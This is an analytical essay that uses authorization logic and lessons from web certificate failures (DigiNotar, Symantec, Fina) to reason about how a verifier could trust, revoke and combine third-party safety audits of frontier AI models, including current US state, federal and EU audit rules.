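BL also keeps a version of the unit axiom for looked-up facts, so V shouldn't count "A says deployed(D)" as confirmation from A.

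V could keep revocation out of the logic altogether. The file system in Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning's *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates* does this by storing revoked certificates in a database table. A trusted program checks each proof once and issues a pass listing the certificates the proof used. Whenever someone uses the pass to open a file, the system checks that none of those certificates is in the table. V's approval of M could carry a similar list, which a buyer's computer could check against a table of revoked certificates each time it loaded M. The paper notes that revocation then "has no representation in the logic", so if V stores its proof for later investigation, it should also store the table's contents from the day of the proof.

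### When an auditor loses its accreditation

Suppose R withdraws A's accreditation. V has to decide what happens to the findings A signed while it was accredited. In 2001 Hagström and colleagues classified ways of revoking delegated permissions, based on schemes from database systems. As Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain, the classification combines three choices:

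- A *global* revocation also affects everyone to whom A passed its permission, and a *local* one affects only A.
- A *strong* revocation overrides permissions that A got from others who depend on R, and a *weak* one leaves them in place.
- A *delete* removes the permission, which someone may grant again. A *negative* revocation is a standing ban, which blocks new grants until R lifts it.

The classification wasn't designed for audit findings, but V can treat A's findings as something A passed on. Suppose R has authorised a regional body, S, to accredit auditors, and S has also accredited A.

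| Revocation by R | A's earlier findings | A's later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Weak local delete | Stand | Count through S |
| Weak global delete | Stand only if S's accreditation supports them | Count through S |
| Strong local delete | Stand | Void until someone accredits A again |
| Strong global delete | Void | Void until someone accredits A again |
| Weak local negative | Stand | Count through S, while R's own accreditation stays blocked |
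| Weak global negative | Stand only if S's accreditation supports them | Count through S, while R's own accreditation stays blocked |
| Strong local negative | Stand | Void until R lifts the ban, whatever S does |
| Strong global negative | Void | Void until R lifts the ban, whatever S does |

Cramer and Casini consider a weak ban contradictory because a ban is supposed to block other people's grants, while a weak revocation leaves those grants in place.

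The right choice depends on why R acted. If A stopped auditing biological misuse because its specialists left, V should void only later findings. If A invented results, V should also void its clean findings from before the withdrawal, and R should ban it. If A began inventing results in February 2026, V would want to keep A's earlier work, but none of the eight types has a cut-off date. With explicit time, R could sign that A was accredited from January 2025 to January 2026. V would then need someone other than A to date the reports, because A could backdate a new one.

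V shouldn't treat all of A's findings alike. If A has been discredited but once reported that a model gave serious help, discarding that report would remove a warning. V can instead have someone else try the same prompt.

Cramer and Casini also found faults in the original definitions. Suppose R has accredited both A and a rival firm, X, and A has the power to accredit others. If R carries out a strong global delete on A, X is unaffected. But if A accredits X just before R acts, X loses both that accreditation and the one it got directly from R. A firm that expected to lose its accreditation could use this to remove a competitor's. Deletion also leaves no record to restore, so if the official who removed A's accreditation turns out to be corrupt, A stays unaccredited until someone accredits it again. Cramer and Casini prefer to deactivate the old permission, so that it becomes active again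 when the official loses the power to revoke.

If R bans A and S accredits it, V needs a rule for which statement wins. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, lists several, such as letting the ban win, letting the newest statement win, or giving priority to whoever comes earlier in the chain. It shows that under two published versions of the last rule, someone can get access even if every chain leading to them includes a principal who has banned them. Under the version that prevents this, deciding who has access is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in polynomial time. If every auditor and accreditor has exactly one accreditor above it, V can decide in time that grows only with the square of the number of principals.

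People also disagree about whether revoking one certificate should affect others. Suppose R and S have both certified A's key, and R revokes its certificate because a thief has the key. Li and Feigenbaum report an argument by Barbara Fox and Brian LaMacchia that S's certificate should become invalid too, since the key is stolen regardless of who certified it. Li and Feigenbaum disagree, because this would let any issuer block the use of a key by certifying it and then revoking the certificate. They would instead let V's own policy require separate proof that nobody has stolen the key.

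### Findings that V never sees

A company could commission five audits and show V only the best two, and V's rules couldn't detect the other three.

Withholding unfavorable audits can make weak evidence look much stronger. Suppose a policy requires two audits that find no danger, model M is dangerous, and each audit independently has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If a company commissions two audits, both will miss it 9% of the time. If it commissions five, at least two will miss it 47% of the time, and the company can submit only those.

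V could require companies to register audits in advance, as medical researchers register clinical trials before they start. The company and the auditor would enter each audit in a register before testing, and R would sign the complete list for M. V would then require a favourable result from every auditor on the list. This can be done without "not". In BL's case study, the security officer for every project linked to a classified file has to approve the file's secrecy level, and the rules work down the list one officer at a time. V could do the same:

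```
clean(M, empty list)
clean(M, x followed by L)  if  x says notfound(help, M)  and  clean(M, L)
```

If one auditor on R's list found serious help, or never reported, the proof stops at that name.

The company could still pay for an unregistered trial, learn which methods miss M's problems, and register only auditors who use those methods. Registration therefore works only if auditors refuse unregistered work. The company might also cancel an audit that is going badly, so V should treat a cancelled audit like a missing report.

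R could also quietly remove an entry. An append-only public log, like those used for web certificates, makes this detectable. The log's operator regularly publishes a digest of every entry so far, so changing or removing an old entry would make the log inconsistent with earlier digests. But the operator could show V one version of the log and everyone else another, so observers have to compare their digests. Li and Xia propose tests for shared evidence about AI agents that cover omitted records and inconsistent versions, but they haven't built a prototype. A log would also give V the independent dates it needs if A tries to backdate a report, though it can't reveal an audit that nobody entered.

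### Recording disagreement

Suppose A gets no serious help from M on its forty prompts, and F then gets serious help with a different prompt. Both findings can be true. They conflict only when V uses the bridge, the premise that A's test would have found the capability. F has shown that this premise is false, which also casts doubt on whether other models that passed A's test lack the capability.

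Engineers who write safety arguments call a reason for doubt a *defeater*. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, from *undercutting* ones, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support it. F's result rebuts the claim that M gives no serious help. B's discovery about the training data only undercuts the claim that M's safeguards work, because the safeguards may still be effective. V should respond to F's result by asking the company to fix M, and to B's discovery by commissioning a test with new attacks.

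Someone can also answer a defeater. If F's graders misread M's reply, F's objection fails and A's result counts again. A monotonic logic can't by itself withdraw a conclusion and then restore it. V could require R to sign a complete list of the doubts raised about a finding, and then check that each has an answer.

V also needs a way to store conflicting findings without drawing unrelated conclusions from them. Dougherty and colleagues use separate "permit" and "deny" rules and allow for requests that neither covers, but they set aside policies that both permit and deny the same request. In the 1970s the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for computers that receive information from several sources. In this logic, a statement can have one of four values, which are reported true, reported false, both, or neither. Conflicting reports about M's safeguards then don't imply that its weights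 are secure, whereas in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.

V still has to check the reports behind each value. Suppose its reports conflict on whether M is free of dangerous help, and it has no report on the safeguards because B withdrew. In Belnap's logic, the combined claim that M is both free of dangerous help and has good safeguards gets the value "false", because at least one report contradicts part of the claim and no report supports all of it. If V published only "false", readers wouldn't know that the reports on dangerous help conflict or that the safeguards report is missing.

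### When the model or the test changes

Suppose the company retrains M in June. Findings about the March version don't apply to the new one, but V doesn't have to start again. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends reopening only the evidence that an update affects. Task definitions and scoring procedures can often stay, but claims about the model's output need new evidence if the model has changed materially. In V's derivation, A and B would have to test again, and the company would have to confirm which version it gave A. The certificates for the auditors' keys would still be valid. C's finding might still apply if the new weights are on the same servers, but V would need a signed statement from C to that effect.

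V can do this only if it learns of the update. *Silent Updates* (2026) asks, among other things, whether the public can match an AI provider's deployed model to a published safety evaluation, and whether the provider repeats the evaluation after an update. A company's own trigger for retesting may also be too narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule calling for a further risk assessment of a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". As quoted, the rule wouldn't cover an update that weakened M's safeguards without making M more capable.

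Age alone is a poor guide to whether a finding still holds. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that nobody can work out a general penalty for old evidence from its age in days. A new model may barely change the results on an easy task but cross an important threshold on a harder one. On one coding benchmark, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the prompts and tools also differed. V should therefore use a 90-day limit as a backstop and also name events that reopen a finding. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to state these events in advance, including changes to the model, test questions leaking into training data, and scores so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models.

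The effect of a new elicitation method (a better way to get a model to show what it can do) is harder to notice, because M hasn't changed, so its digest still matches and every finding still looks current. But tests that used the old method may have missed something the model can do. V would have to reconsider the bridge for every model that passed such a test, so one published technique could reopen dozens of approvals. Findings that a model does give serious help would be unaffected.

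In 2026 the evaluator METR revised its results for models that had not changed. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR added tasks and changed its testing software. METR also fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains this correction and adds that the results depend more on modelling assumptions as models approach the limit of the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

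If V had approved only models with a time horizon under five hours, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed on the original figure and failed on the revised one. A full 20% correction would lower the revised figure to 4 hours 16 minutes, and the model would pass again. A's record already identifies the versions of the model and the test, and it should also identify the version of the analysis.

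## Who is trusted to audit what

In the long derivation, V simply declared that A controls reports of its own tests, B controls findings about M's safeguards and C controls findings about security. A real regulator would have to defend those declarations, ideally by pointing to someone who had checked that A can test for biological misuse and doesn't depend on the company. At the end of 2026, no public body seems to make such checks for frontier AI models. Some laws and voluntary commitments now call for outside audits, but they mostly let the company choose its auditor.

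### What the current rules provide

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company is to have internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the clause on auditors, which says a company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are working. The clause does not specify the auditor's payment, access or qualifications.

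The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor could therefore start a month before the company has written the standards to audit against, and has no deadline for finishing. A government task force agreed these dates with the companies and might one day take on R's role, but none of the commitments gives it a say in choosing the auditors.

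Under Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, a large developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act otherwise follows the same template as laws in California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Those laws generally rely on what developers disclose about themselves.

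The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. A summary of the audit and a redacted report must come out within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them. Breaking the law can cost a developer up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

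The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover topics including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and third-party evaluations. If the framework promises an outside test for biological misuse, the auditor can confirm that the test took place. V would still need the tester's own finding to determine the result.

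The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers work much more like A's. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. The code's safety and security chapter commits them to having independent external evaluators test a model for serious risks. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security, but the company decides who meets these conditions.

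A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the code also requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. It still selects the evaluators, but it must publish the criteria it uses.

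| | White House accord | Illinois act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays | The company, which hires the auditor | The company, which retains the auditor | Left open, but access after release is free |
| Access | Left open | Whatever the act requires for a compliance audit | Enough to test the risk, including versions with few safeguards |
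| Accreditation by subject | None | None | None, though evaluators need expertise in the risk they test |

The AI Act contains an exception to this pattern, in which the regulator chooses the auditor. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do the work, with access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

California and Virginia may eventually provide something like R. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and testified for California's, describes the two states' new laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The state's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 requires a study of how to license auditors,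 which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

From registration alone, V would learn that A may sell audits in California, but not that A can recognise a dangerous answer about a pathogen. Accreditation in older fields is more specific. A testing laboratory accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 gets a list of the kinds of test its accreditation covers. V could use such a list as the set T in "A speaks for R regarding T", so that A's authority wouldn't extend to subjects in which nobody had checked A's competence.

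### Two of these premises as formulas

If V based its trust on the Illinois arrangement, the premise might be:

```
(company says retained(A)) and independent(A, company)
    →  A controls complied(company, F)
```

F is the company's published framework, identified by its digest. V adopts this premise by choice, because a law that requires an audit doesn't by itself oblige the state to believe the auditor.

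V also needs a reason to accept independent(A, company). If only A and the company vouch for it, V is relying on the two parties with the most to gain from saying yes. To get from complied(company, F) to "M is acceptable", V needs the further premise that a company which follows F produces acceptable models. The company wrote F, so unless V has read it and thinks it is strict enough, V is letting the company set its own standard.

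A premise based on the EU code would look like this:

```
(company says qualified(A, p))
    →  A controls notfound(p, M, T, E)
```

Here p is a risk, such as biological misuse, T is A's task set, and E is A's effort and access. This premise gives V a finding about M itself, but only on the subject A is qualified for. However, the company is doing R's job. V could fix that by replacing "company" with "R", if someone set up an R.

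The accord would give V a premise like the first, with "the company's controls are working" in place of "the company complied with F". The premise would still contain the word "independent", which nobody has defined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for leaving open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. She points out that two developers could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. V's computer would derive the same conclusion from either audit.

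### Should the company choose and pay?

There is a reasonable case for letting companies pick their auditors. Financial auditing mostly works this way, and an auditor has a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that signed off on Enron's books and collapsed as a result. A company may also give deeper access to a firm it trusts with its secrets than to one the government imposes. Cost matters too, and Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, warns that very expensive audits would exclude smaller developers.

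Some would leave even more to the companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the companies' self-policing and thought an outsider would find it very hard to get into such complex models. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the voluntary framework a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

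The Andersen case also counts against relying on reputation, because Andersen signed off on Enron's books despite having so much to lose. Reputation works even less well when mistakes go unnoticed, and if A misses a dangerous capability, years may pass before anyone discovers it.

The main argument against letting companies choose their auditors is that an auditor who reports a serious problem may not get next year's contract. A ban on financial interests doesn't remove this incentive to stay quiet unless it also covers the audit fee. Desai adds that a firm may review controls it helped design, or may agree to a narrow scope, which leads customers to mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. The narrow-scope problem is the first laundering route, in which someone reports a weak test as "passed".

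Competition can make this worse, because a company that only wants a certificate has little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The argument could still be right even though established audit firms would probably profit from stricter rules.

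The best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a random sample of factories. Each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

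The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model. Even so, V could copy most of the design. Companies would pay into a fund, R would assign an auditor accredited for the subject, and a second auditor would rerun some of the prompts.

### Do companies act on what auditors find?

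An independent finding does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company attributed to the finding. It also found policy effects for 40 of 211 adverse findings, only one of which led to binding action.

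Companies may have fixed some of that 86% of problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. But V can't use a repair it doesn't know about. If F reports that M gives serious help and the company later says it has fixed the problem, V should ask F or another auditor to test the new version. The accord instead has the company's own team and board committee make sure that someone fixes the problems.

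### Smart cards: building on another laboratory's report

Other professions already have rules for relying on someone else's assessment. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, includes such rules for smart cards. A bank card contains a chip from one company and often software from another. One laboratory tests the chip by attacking it, and a second evaluates the finished card without repeating all of those tests.

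The second laboratory works from a special report by the first, which has more detail about the attacks than the public certificate but leaves out many of the chip maker's secrets. It checks that the card contains the right version of the chip and that the software follows the chip maker's security guidance. Then it attacks the chip and software together. If L is the chip laboratory and H the version of the chip, the second laboratory's premise is roughly:

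```
L controls resists(H)   if   the card contains H,
                             the software follows the guidance for H,
                             L's report is at most 18 months old
```

The European guidance for smart cards sets the 18-month limit because attackers get better even though the chip doesn't change. A report older than that needs a fresh assessment against current attacks. V faces the same problem when someone finds a better way to elicit M's capabilities.

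This rule prevents the second kind of laundering, in which someone applies a finding about one version to another. It would suit products built on M. An auditor of a customer's chatbot could use A's findings if the digests matched and the customer had kept M's filters on. But 18 months is far too long for a model that the company retrains after three months.

### Group accounts: one auditor answers for everything

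A multinational company may have subsidiaries in thirty countries, many of them audited by local firms. The lead auditor signs one opinion on the whole group's accounts. The international standard for group audits, ISA 600 (Revised), applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2023. It makes the lead auditor responsible for directing, supervising and reviewing the local firms' work, and for checking that they are competent and independent.

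The lead auditor can't pass the blame to a local firm. Its report normally may not even mention the local firms, and if a law requires it to, the report must make clear that the lead auditor's responsibility is undiminished. For a shareholder, the delegation looks like this:

```
lead controls fair(group accounts)
no local auditor speaks for the lead
```

The lead auditor may rely on a local firm's evidence but never automatically adopts the firm's conclusion. This resembles a delegation of depth zero, since only what the lead signs counts.

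The rule helps close the first laundering route because a local firm must report errors it found that the subsidiary didn't correct, not just "passed". The lead auditor then judges what those errors mean for the group. The standard also requires the lead auditor to set a lower tolerance for error in each subsidiary than in the group as a whole, because small errors can add up to a large one.

For M, a lead auditor would review the work of A, B and C and sign "M is acceptable" itself. It would also be responsible for anything that none of their three audits covered. But V might then see only the lead auditor's name and lose the record of whose statement each step relies on. American standards allow a compromise in which the lead auditor states that another firm audited part of the group and divides responsibility with it. V could also ask for the full derivation along with the lead auditor's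 signature. It would be harder to find a firm that knows enough about biology, safeguards and security to supervise all three audits.

### Service companies: leaving out the subcontractor

When a business outsources its payroll or data storage, it wants to know whether the service company's controls work. The service company hires an auditor to write a report for its customers, called a SOC report in the United States. If the service company uses a subcontractor, such as a cloud provider, the auditor can either test the subcontractor's controls too or exclude them from the report.

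A report with a carve-out describes what the subcontractor does but excludes its controls from the audit. It also lists the controls that the subcontractor needs to have in place. Suppose the company keeps M's weights with a cloud provider, and C carves out the provider. V's premise about C should then be:

```
C controls (cloud-controls-work → secure(M))
```

C vouches only for the conditional, just as A vouched for its result only on the condition that the company had given it access to M. V needs separate evidence that the condition holds, usually from an audit of the cloud provider. That audit may carve out another subcontractor, in which case V needs audits of further subcontractors until no conditions remain. V should also check that the reports cover the same period.

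Carve-outs close the fourth laundering route, in which someone uses authority on one subject for another, by limiting C's authority to the systems it examined. This protection fails if the company says only that it "has a SOC report" in its brochure, because a buyer who reads no further won't learn that C left out the servers that hold the weights.

None of these three rules would catch a company that hires several auditors and shows V only the favourable reports. US stock market regulation offers a partial remedy. A listed company must announce publicly when its auditor resigns or is dismissed, and must disclose any recent disagreements with that auditor. If AI developers had to do the same, V would at least learn which auditor had left and could contact it.

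## How deployed certificate systems failed

The largest delegation system in use is the one that lets browsers recognise websites. When someone visits a website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that web address. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), a company or public body that should first check that whoever requested the certificate controls the address. Browsers don't know most CAs' keys in advance, so they follow a chain of certificates. The first certifies the website's key, the next certifies the key that signed the first, and so on up to a root key that the maker of the browser or operating system has chosen to trust. The list of trusted root keys is called the root store.

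In the running example, a CA corresponds to R, the browser corresponds to V, and whoever maintains the root store writes V's premises. Attackers have probed this system for decades, so it provides better evidence than any laboratory prototype of how chains of signed statements fail. Each failure below came from a false premise or a check that the software skipped, not from the rules of inference.

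### DigiNotar and unlimited authority

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose certificates the government used for its online services. A hacker got into its web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached its secure network on 1 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, which summarises the final report by the security company Fox-IT. The hacker issued 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's addresses. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* puts the number of Iranian users affected at up to 300,000. Eavesdroppers used the certificates for two months, according to *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

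A browser in Iran would have reasoned like this:

```
1. DigiNotar says (key-X speaks for google.com)    signed by the hacker
2. DigiNotar controls (k speaks for w),
   for every key k and every website w             the browser's premise
3. key-X speaks for google.com                     from 1 and 2
```

Line 3 follows correctly, but line 2 was a mistake because it gave every CA authority over every website, including sites that had never dealt with that CA. If browsers had limited DigiNotar to addresses ending in .nl, Google's users would have been safe, but sites under .nl would still have been exposed.

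IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and others stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates in September. This disrupted Dutch government services that had relied on genuine certificates, and DigiNotar went into liquidation. But line 2 still applied to every other CA.

If V lets every accredited auditor control findings about every subject and every model, a thief needs only the least careful auditor's key to sign a clean result for M.

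### The limit that browsers ignored

Nine years earlier, the problem was a limit that had no effect. A shop's certificate confirms the shop's key but doesn't make the shop a CA. The certificate's Basic Constraints field records this by specifying whether the holder may issue further certificates and how long a chain may follow. It does the same job as the yes-or-no delegation field in SPKI.

On 5 August 2002, Benham (2002), in *IE SSL Vulnerability*, announced that Internet Explorer didn't check this field. Anyone with a genuine certificate for any address could use it to issue a certificate for any other address, and the browser would accept the result:

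```
1. A CA says (key-X speaks for shop.com)      genuine
2. key-X says (key-Y speaks for bank.com)     forged by the shop
3. key-Y speaks for bank.com                  accepted by the browser
```

Line 3 doesn't follow, because key-X speaks only for the shop. The written rules were sound and the CA had told the truth, but the software didn't apply the rules.

The Konqueror browser, from a different developer, had the same flaw, according to HITB's *SSL defeated in IE and Konqueror* (2002). On 4 September, Microsoft's *Certificate Validation Flaw Could Enable Identity Spoofing* (2002) rated the problem critical and announced a fix. The Windows flaw wasn't confined to Internet Explorer, because it was in CryptoAPI, a part of Windows that many programs use to check certificates.

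Some certificates had no Basic Constraints field. Pidgorny, replying to Benham on the same mailing list, pointed out that Verisign, then a leading CA, still offered older-format certificates without the field. A checker therefore also needs a rule for missing fields, and the safe rule is to treat a missing permission as a refusal.

Even if R forbids A to accredit anyone else, V's checker could still accept a firm that A has accredited. V should therefore test the checker on proofs that ought to fail.

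### Symantec's partners and their audits

Symantec was one of the largest CAs, with more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015, according to Google. Later that year it emerged that Symantec staff had been issuing test certificates for addresses that belonged to other organisations, including Google. Symantec admitted to 23 of them in its first report. Google (2015) quickly found more in public records and asked Symantec to explain why its own investigation had missed them. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, says in its list *CA/Symantec Issues* that the practice had gone on since 2009.

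A bigger problem emerged in January 2017. Symantec had let four regional partners, CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, check applicants and issue certificates under Symantec's keys. The certificates didn't record which partner had done the work, so a browser could derive only "Symantec says this key speaks for this site", just as V lost the name of B's laboratory when B used a plain handoff.

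CrossCert, a South Korean company, improperly issued at least 127 certificates. Some were for addresses that neither it nor Symantec controlled and that CrossCert had not properly checked. Symantec's software flagged some of the problems, but CrossCert's employees could override the flags, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides.

As the investigation continued, Google's count of affected certificates rose from 127 to at least 30,000. Mozilla reports that CrossCert had issued over 10,000 certificates and the other partners over 20,000, so the larger figure seems to cover certificates whose checks could no longer be relied on. It doesn't mean that 30,000 websites had impostors.

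All four partners had outside auditors. Ernst & Young's Korean firm signed an opinion on CrossCert for the year to 30 June 2014. The firm found that management's assertion about CrossCert's controls was "fairly stated, in all material respects". In the same document, it said it was giving no view on the quality of CrossCert's services beyond the audit criteria, or on whether they suited a customer's purpose.

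When Mozilla asked how Symantec had supervised CrossCert, Symantec replied that it had relied on the clean audit and on the auditor's opinion. Symantec also said in its defence that most categories of problem certificate appeared after CrossCert's last audit, and that the remaining category had ended before the period that audit covered.

Mozilla found this defence weak, because several of the partners' audits had obvious gaps:

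- CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, so the audit didn't cover all the Symantec roots under which it could issue certificates. Symantec noticed only in 2017.
- Certisur's audits were of the wrong type. They didn't test compliance with the Baseline Requirements, the industry's rules for website certificates.
- Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016. An audit later found an insecure network, badly trained staff and access to the issuing system by people who shouldn't have had it.

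Certisign's audits appeared to be in order, although the latest was overdue. Symantec made Certsuperior fix its faults, but until it closed the partner programme, it didn't check whether those faults had led to bad certificates. Mozilla also noticed that a partner's bad audit didn't lead to any reservation in Symantec's main audit, so anyone who read only the main audit would have missed the warning.

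Here the browsers applied sound rules to false premises. They accepted that Symantec controlled statements about websites' keys, which was reasonable only if the partners did their checks. Symantec's reason for believing that they did was roughly this:

```
(auditor says compliant(CrossCert, some roots))
    →  CrossCert controls certificates under all roots
```

A computer could have detected the mismatch between "some" and "all" if the audit had listed its roots in a fixed field and someone had written a rule to compare the two lists.

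Symantec had also extended trust without meaning to. From 2009 it signed certificates that connected its chain to the US government's internal certificate system, which included unaudited CAs. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made browsers trust every certificate in the government's system. "Speaks for" is transitive, so one signature was enough to extend trust that far. The last of these connecting certificates expired in July 2016.

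Removing Symantec took much longer than removing DigiNotar. Symantec accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox's data, although Google thought this overstated the likely disruption. Google worried that a sudden ban would fill the web with error messages and teach people to ignore them. Under Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject the older certificates from about April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October 2018. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome carried out the removal in stages.

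If one auditor has tested most of the models on the market, V may be unable to reject that auditor's findings promptly, even after learning that the auditor's subcontractors did careless work.

### Certificate Transparency and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

The DigiNotar attack led to a system for exposing false certificates, Certificate Transparency. It works like this:

1. Before or when it issues a certificate, a CA submits it to public logs, which several independent organisations run.
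2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate.
3. The website sends the timestamps along with its certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs.
4. Website owners, or services acting for them, search the logs for certificates that they didn't request.

Google quickly found more Symantec test certificates in Certificate Transparency logs. But the logs don't stop a CA from issuing a false certificate, and an attacker can use one before the domain owner notices it. The logs also don't show which certificates are false, so the owner has to recognise the ones it never requested.

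The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs a service at the numeric address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the addresses of websites for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Nobody was checking certificates for the address closely enough to notice until September 2025. Someone with one of the matching private keys could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina and whose traffic they could intercept.

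The certificates were in the public logs, where Cloudflare could have found them. Cloudflare runs a log itself and offers customers a service that warns them about unexpected certificates. But its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numeric addresses. It also produced too many alerts for staff to review by hand, so Cloudflare hadn't switched on alerts for all its own domains. On 2 and 3 September, outsiders sent two reports to Cloudflare's vulnerability programme, and staff misjudged both. The company investigated only after a third report appeared on a public mailing list.

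Microsoft began blocking the certificates within about ten hours, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing and that it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this. The default root stores of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome didn't include Fina, so the main risk was to Windows users.

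In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic gives the CA's own account, reporting thirteen mis-issued certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle. Since 2019, Fina's published procedures had allowed it to issue test certificates from its live system. It issued the thirteen certificates without automated error checks. Staff regularly checked a sample of issued certificates, but by mistake the sample included only customers' certificates. Fina already had annual audits, but Croatia's regulator asked for an extra one. Fina chose a firm that had never audited it before, and the firm delivered its report in February 2026.

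The browsers' logic had worked as designed, but it relied on the false premise that Fina checked who controlled an address before signing a certificate for it. The blog Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from Fina, less than 0.00002% of the total, yet Windows accepted Fina's certificates for any address on the internet. DigiNotar had been trusted just as broadly fourteen years earlier.

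The logs helped partly by luck. Unlike browsers, most software that looks up addresses doesn't require proof that a certificate is in a log, so it would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs.

A public log of AI findings would have a further weakness. Unlike website owners, who have good reason to object to a false certificate for their site, a company has no reason to object to a false finding that its model is safe.

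### Revocation that nobody checked

Once a CA has revoked a certificate, browsers should stop accepting it. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) examined 74 scans of the entire public IPv4 internet and found that about 8% of the certificates websites were serving had been revoked. Many of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a software flaw discovered in 2014 that could expose a website's private key, so the figure may be unusually high.

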